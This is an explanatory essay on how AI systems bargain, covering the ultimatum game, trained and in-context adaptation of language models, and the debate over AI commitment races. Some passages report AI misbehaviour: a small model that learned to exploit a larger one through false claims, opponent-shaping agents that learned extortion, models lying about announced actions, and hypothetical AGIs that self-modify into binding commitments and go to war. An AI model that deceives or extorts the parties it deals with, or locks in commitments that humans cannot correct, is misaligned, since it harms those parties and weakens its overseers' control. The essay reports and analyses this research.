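With standard training methods, nearly all games eventually ended the same way, and learning stalled. Under these methods, a model learns from the difference between a game's result and the usual result, so it has nothing to learn from when every result is the same. Wang and colleagues prevented this by giving more weight to rare outcomes. Their 4-billion-parameter model won 34% of its games against three commercial models, compared with about 28% for the best standard method and under 2% before training. Win rates do not show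 how much the models offered or where they set their thresholds.

Training can make a model a better negotiator. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, had models practise dividing items with copies of themselves and repeatedly trained them on the more successful conversations. The models' scores rose 14- to 17-fold, and they did better with people. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a trained model with 30 billion parameters gained more than twice as much from negotiations as far larger models did. Neither result shows what happens to a responder's threshold when the only choices are to accept an offer or leave both sides with nothing.

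### Adapting without further training

A language model can also change its behaviour during a conversation. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any text. The weights stay the same during a conversation, but the model responds to what has already happened in it. In *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023), models play five rounds of the ultimatum game, and the prompt for each round lists all earlier choices and payoffs. A proposer could use this record to offer less after an acceptance, but it would start afresh in a new conversation unless someone gave it the record again.

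Li and Shirado saw this kind of adaptation in ten rounds of the public goods game. GPT-4o contributed less often when it played with o1, and o1 contributed more often when it played with GPT-4o. Their behaviour converged, although neither model was being trained.

A deployed model whose weights do not change between conversations is close to a fixed player for anyone who trains another model against it, but being fixed helps a player only if it insists on good terms. Piche and colleagues trained a small model to play Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that they left unchanged and set to reason only briefly. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the larger one. Sometimes it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins, and the larger model accepted this. When the fixed opponent was a model trained with Advantage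 Alignment, the learner found no way to exploit it and learned to cooperate.

The thresholds that Li and Shirado measured would similarly affect what a proposer learns. If R1 kept answering as it did in their test, a proposer trained against it would probably learn to offer between 25 and 30 points out of 100. If most of o1's thresholds were indeed close to zero, a proposer trained against o1 would learn to offer almost nothing, even though it would occasionally be refused.

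## What the results imply for arguments about AI commitment races

Learners in these models settle on a split without anyone planning it. A well-known argument about advanced AI, made by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), instead concerns agents that foresee how others will respond and can bind themselves. He argues that such agents will rush to commit and may lock themselves into conflicts that harm everyone involved.

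### Why planners would race

The argument concerns consequentialists, by which Kokotajlo means agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences and do not care how their options came about. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats themselves. A consequentialist responder accepts 1 unit out of 40 even when the proposer has deliberately left her nothing better.

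Between two agents that can commit, the one that commits first can take most of the pie. The usual illustration is Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other can then only swerve or crash.

An agent gives way to any commitment it knows about when it decides, including one it has only predicted, so a commitment can come "first" without being made earlier in time. Thinking carefully about an opponent can therefore weaken an agent's position. This is why Kokotajlo expects agents to commit while they still know little and are most likely to choose badly. Each agent gains by committing sooner, even though the group would do better if they all waited to learn more.

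In his example of a disaster, two AGIs (AI systems with general abilities at least equal to a person's) each modify themselves to punish bullying, but they define bullying by different standards of fair division. Years later they meet and end up in all-out war.

Two reasonable standards can disagree about how to divide the same resource. Suppose two AGIs divide 40 units, and the second can use at most 20. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives each of them 20. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could have had. Here that fraction is two thirds, so the first gets 26.7 and the second 13.3. If the first has committed to giving no more than 13.3 and the second to accepting no less than 20, they can never agree.

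Kokotajlo thinks AI systems may be more exposed to this danger than people are. A program can make a lasting commitment by altering its own code, and may be able to prove this more easily than a person could. He does not claim that disastrous commitments are the default outcome, and he says he is not certain the problem is big.

*Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008) models a simpler version of the race, in which both sides can try to bind themselves at a small cost. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q* below 1, the only outcome that survives the repeated removal of dominated strategies is conflict with probability *q*². At a success rate of 90%, conflict occurs 81% of the time.

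Other assumptions give a much more peaceful result. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta (2024) models commitment as a penalty for backing down and finds that bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately, so the power to commit doesn't by itself lead to conflict.

### Updateless agents

Kokotajlo also argues that consequentialists have a strong incentive to become updateless. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned what others would do.

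Consider an updateless responder in the two-offer game who believes that the proposer has an 80% chance of correctly predicting her policy. He offers high only if he correctly predicts that she would refuse a low offer. Accepting low offers would earn her 1, while refusing them would earn her 2 with probability 0.8, or 1.6 on average, so she adopts the policy of refusing. If a low offer then arrives, an ordinary consequentialist would take the 1 unit, but she still refuses because that policy looked best in advance.

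She needs no contract or third-party bet to do this. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. An updateless agent can still learn about its opponent and act on what it learns, but it decides beforehand which kinds of information may change its actions.

### Conceding with a calculated probability

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who devised an earlier decision theory with a similar purpose, thinks only agents who respond foolishly to commitments would race to make them. He replies with an ultimatum game over 10 units, in which he considers 5 each fair. The other player has committed to leave both with nothing unless it gets 6. He would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the other player would average slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5 and would have done at least as well by asking for 5.

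The same calculation works for any demand. If the fair share is *f*, a player facing a demand of *d* concedes with a probability just under *f*/*d*.

| Demand out of 10 | Chance that he concedes | Demanding player's average | His own average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | just under 83% | just under 5 | about 3.3 |
| 8 | just under 63% | just under 5 | about 1.3 |
| 9 | just under 56% | just under 5 | about 0.6 |

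His response depends on the size of the demand and not on when the other player committed to it, so committing earlier gains nothing. He also loses less than he would by always refusing, which would leave him with nothing against every committed demand above 5.

In the two-offer game, a proposer who makes the low offer claims 3 of the 4 units, when the fair share is 2. An agent following Yudkowsky's rule would therefore accept it with a probability just under 2/3. The even split survives among Gale and colleagues' learners up to the same share of accepting responders, because in both cases proposers gain by claiming 3 only if the chance of acceptance is above 2/3. A population in which 60% of responders would accept has the same effect on proposers as one agent who accepts 60% of the time. The agent deliberately keeps its probability fixed, whereas learning and noise can move the population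 past two thirds.

The rule is hard to apply because the conceding player must know how much the other gains from the deal, and the other player must have taken the response into account when choosing its demand. Kokotajlo also answers the more general objection that intelligent agents would surely foresee the bad outcome. He replies that the pressure to commit early may lead them to act before they are wise enough to find a better rule.

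### Different beliefs and different ideas of fairness

Martín Soto, who has worked on the theory of updateless agents, doubts that updatelessness would prevent these clashes. An updateless agent follows the policy that looks best according to its prior, meaning its beliefs before it learns about the other side. Agents with different priors can therefore adopt incompatible policies.

For example, in the two-offer game, the responder from before expects 1.6 from refusing low offers and 1 from accepting them. Suppose the proposer is updateless too, and believes that if he offers low regardless of her policy, there is an 80% chance she will accept. He expects 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 from offering low, compared with 2 from offering high. Both calculations are correct given the beliefs behind them, but he offers low, she refuses, and both get nothing.

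Ideas of fairness can differ in the same way. Yudkowsky's agent chooses its response so that others gain nothing by demanding more than 5. An agent that considers 6 its fair share could use the same method, punishing anyone who insists on a different standard to make them adopt its own. Soto sees no reason why most superintelligent agents would end up with the same standard. He adds that greater intelligence may not help, because the opponents become more intelligent too. Similarly, improving a Go program makes it more likely to beat people but not a copy of itself.

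DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion. A policy of making fair demands and sometimes refusing unfair ones solves the problem if nearly every capable agent adopts it, or if the others choose their best reply to it, but he thinks neither assumption is safe. If two updateless agents both refuse to let the other's demand influence them, they are playing Chicken again. He still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one.

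Limiting the damage from a clash might be easier than preventing it. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposes that each side settle its demand before looking at the other's, with penalties that grow with the overlap between the demands. If both sides claim 51% of a pie, each destroys anything the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%. If they claimed 60% each, the same rule would leave each with 20%, so it works well only when the demands add up to little more than the whole pie.

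The author later found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent might do better by making an exception for opponents who committed without knowing that it would yield to them. Agents would then benefit again from committing early and in ignorance, and the race could return.

### The argument from learning

The models of adaptive learners suggest a different argument, in which the timing of commitments hardly matters. It has three premises.

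1. AI systems bargain as they do because of many small updates in training, and do not work out each game afresh.
2. These updates barely correct mistakes that are cheap or rare, such as being ready to refuse an offer that almost never comes.
3. AI systems bargain in conditions like those they trained in.

If all this is true, AI systems will settle on splits that depend on where they started and on the noise in their training. An agent that never considers how others would react to a commitment has no reason to rush to make one.

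Within the limits on noise and population size described earlier, the models support the claim about mistakes that are rare and reduce payoffs only slightly. They are not evidence that AI systems will bargain only by habit, or that their important bargains will resemble those in their training.

### Agents that work out a reply

A capable agent can calculate that 1 unit is better than nothing even if it has never received such an offer. This can eliminate the willingness to refuse that gradual learning preserves, as happens with learners that switch immediately to whatever pays best. Such an agent is the "coward" in Kokotajlo's argument, and a proposer gains by committing against it.

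However, the split need not change if only some responders calculate. Suppose the usual offer is 9 out of 40. A share *c* of responders work out that they should accept any offer, and the rest insist on 9 out of habit. A proposer who offers 9 keeps 31, and one who offers 1 keeps 39 with probability *c*. Offering 1 earns more on average only if *c* exceeds 31/39, or about 79%. If more than about a fifth of responders act on habit, proposers do better by offering 9, even though the other responders would accept 1.

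Calculating responders can get offers of 9 only while proposers cannot tell them apart from other responders. A proposer who recognises a calculating responder offers her 1 and continues to offer 9 to the rest, so being able to calculate leaves her 8 units worse off.

Calculation doesn't always make an agent more willing to accept, because in more complex games refusing an offer may bring later benefits. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and Bayesian agents in one bargaining game. The Bayesian agents, which calculate from explicit probabilities, often rejected offers, while the language models accepted most of them. Among current language models, explicit reasoning is associated with lower acceptance thresholds in some cases and higher ones in others. Calculation therefore undermines the claim that habits will decide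 the split, but it doesn't settle who gains.

### Bargains that happen once

Learning by trial and error requires repeated bargaining, but an important bargain may happen only once. Two AI systems negotiating control of a scarce resource may have no chance to learn from a refusal. Kokotajlo is also concerned with such cases, because concern for reputation usually discourages threats when the stakes are low and the parties will meet others later.

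In a bargain of this kind, agents rely on habits from other situations. Some of these habits may never have been properly tested, because learning barely corrects rare mistakes. In Gale and colleagues' model, for example, 47% of responders can stay ready to refuse a low offer and lose almost nothing by it, because such offers are rare.

If these responders moved to a place where every proposer offers low, the same habit of rejecting low offers would lose them 1 unit per game, and 47% of bargains would fail. The replicator equation would raise acceptance to 99% in about 4.5 units of time if the game continued, but nothing corrects the habit in a game played only once. The premise about rare mistakes then predicts conflict, because the premise about similar conditions has failed.

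Developers could first let a system practise against simulated opponents. The system would then learn a split that suits those opponents, but the opponent it eventually meets might be different.

### Policies that others can read

A learned threshold works like a commitment if the proposer can discover it and the responder cannot change it. Trained models can easily meet both conditions, since their weights often stay fixed after release and anyone with access can test how they respond. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, lists frozen weights as a counterpart of credible commitment. It describes the value of commitment as the gain from timescale separation, where one side changes more slowly than the other.

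Suppose one company releases a responder with a fixed threshold, and another company then trains a proposer against it. The proposer learns to match the threshold, whether it is 8 or 30 out of 40. The responder's training history set the threshold, but the proposer had to adapt to it because the responder was released first.

A company that understood this would want to make its system demanding and release it first. The companies could therefore race even if their AI systems never planned a commitment. If each company released a demanding system before seeing the other's, the two systems would refuse each other's terms.

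Visible policies can also help agents cooperate. In an open-source game, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) finds that language models can write programs that analyse an opponent's code and adapt to it. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) has a language model interpret strategies written in ordinary prose. Two strategies with similar conditions for cooperating can recognise each other and cooperate.

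Conditional programs work best when both sides want the same cooperative outcome. DiGiovanni points out that they can secure cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but leave open which of several acceptable splits two bargainers should choose. For example, a strategy that offers 8 to anyone who offers 8 in return will not match one that offers 16 to anyone who offers 16 in return.

### Learners that discover commitment

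Gradual learning can lead an agent to commit. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu and Subramanian (2025) gave agents the option of binding themselves to proposed plans. They trained the agents with policy gradients, a standard method that changes behaviour in small steps towards higher reward. These agents obtained higher returns than agents trained with the comparison methods. Commitment helped them cooperate, so agents that learn to commit do not necessarily learn to threaten.

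Research on opponent shaping, however, shows that agents can learn to exploit opponents that are still learning. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) found that every shaping method it tested produced extortion-like policies against naive learners in simple repeated games. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), a language model trained as a shaper averaged a payoff of 3.96 per step in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Its opponent, another language model that was still learning, averaged 0.1, less than it would have received from mutual defection.

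These agents were trained to be effective shapers. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, for instance, the shapers repeatedly faced new, untrained opponents, so they could discover how their behaviour influenced an opponent's learning from start to finish. An agent that responds only to its latest payoffs has much less chance to discover this.

A language model may also have learned about commitment from text. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini reasoned explicitly about commitment in 62% to 85% of games. This is weak evidence that a model would bind itself in a real negotiation, but it makes it hard to assume that trained systems will overlook the option.

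It is less clear that training would make a system updateless. DiGiovanni sees no clear selection pressure for this and notes that some reinforcement learning algorithms favour agents that consider only what their actions will cause. Such an agent can still commit in advance if it expects the commitment to cause better offers.

Learning does discourage commitments that clash and leave both sides with nothing. If such clashes happen often in training, ordinary updates will correct the mistake. But agents learn to avoid them only with the partners they train with.

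### Two groups trained apart

Suppose one company trains a group of agents to play the ultimatum game with each other, taking turns in the two roles. The agents settle on offering and requiring 8 out of 40. Another company does the same, its agents settle on 16, and the two groups then play each other.

| Proposer's group | Responder's group | Result | Payoffs, proposer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | Accepted | 32, 8 |
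| 16 | 16 | Accepted | 24, 16 |
| 8 | 16 | Refused | 0, 0 |
| 16 | 8 | Accepted | 24, 16 |

Within its own group, every agent averages 20 per game. Across groups, the 16 group rejects every offer of 8, and the 8 group accepts every offer of 16. With alternating roles, agents from the 8 group average 8 and agents from the 16 group average 12. Together they get 20 of the 40 units, so half the value is lost.

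Conflict has arisen without a commitment race, since no agent threatened another, tried to move first or foresaw how others would respond. Each used the offer and threshold that had worked in its own group. The groups also don't need different learning rules to differ, since Gale and colleagues' learners could reach different splits just by starting from different thresholds. The noise in their runs would not sustain 16, but partly visible thresholds could.

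If the agents keep learning, they can fix the mismatch. In games where the 8 group proposes, raising the offer to 16 earns a proposer 24 for certain. Keeping it at 8 earns 32 only if the responder accepts, so raising the offer earns more on average if fewer than three quarters of responders would accept 8.

Suppose that 99% of proposers offer 8 and 99% of responders reject anything below 16, while the remaining 1% of proposers offer 16 and the remaining 1% of responders accept 8. At first almost no pairs would reach a deal. A proposer who raises his offer to 16 gains 24, while a responder who lowers her threshold to 8 gains 8, so the proposers adapt faster. Under the replicator equations, with equal learning speeds and no noise, nearly all proposers end up offering 16, while the share of responders who would accept 8 rises only to about 5%.

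This calculation assumes that proposers can tell which group a responder belongs to. If they cannot, they raise their offers when more than a quarter of the responders they meet belong to the 16 group. Responders in the 8 group then receive 16 as well.

Agents that no longer learn could use Yudkowsky's rule instead. A responder from the 16 group considers 24 the proposer's fair share, but an offer of 8 leaves him 32. She would therefore accept it with probability just under 24/32, or three quarters. The loss falls from half the value to about an eighth, and average payoffs rise to almost 20 for the 8 group and about 15 for the 16 group.

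The rule works less well for teaching a gradual learner. If responders accept 8 in 74% of cases, a proposer who offers 8 averages 23.68, only 0.32 less than he would earn by offering 16. An agent that works out its best reply would still offer 16. But under the replicator equations, proposers would take 75 times as long to switch to 16 as they would if responders always refused 8. A responder facing learners therefore has to choose between getting more agreements now and having proposers learn faster.

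### Evidence from separately trained systems

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, observed similar failures between AI agents. In one of their games, two players repeatedly choose between two options. If both choose the first, one player gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose the second, they get 2 each, and if their choices differ, they get nothing. Agreeing on the first option gives the larger total, while agreeing on the second gives more to the worse-off player.

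Agents that had trained together coordinated well. Agents that had trained separately did slightly worse if they aimed at the same standard, and much worse if one aimed at the larger total and the other aimed to reduce inequality. Neither agent gains from a mismatch in this game, so the failure did not come from greed or an attempt to exploit the other player.

One of the training methods specified no standard, and different runs settled on different outcomes. Agents from different runs then failed to coordinate, so this case is the closest match to the two groups in the ultimatum game. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has only one obvious way to cooperate, separately trained agents still cooperated.

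In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three frontier language models in six games in which each player announced an action before choosing one. Some models treated the announcements as binding, while others treated them as non-binding "cheap talk". The resulting payoff gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. Shi and colleagues conclude that developers who combine models from different companies need to test them together before deployment.

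Stastny and colleagues also built agents that could switch between standards when they noticed that a partner was following a different one. These agents failed to coordinate only when they had no acceptable standard in common. But when a partner would accept only one standard, the flexible agent always ended up following it. A company that expects its system to deal with flexible ones therefore has a reason to release an inflexible one, and if its competitors reason the same way, the companies' systems may fail to agree.
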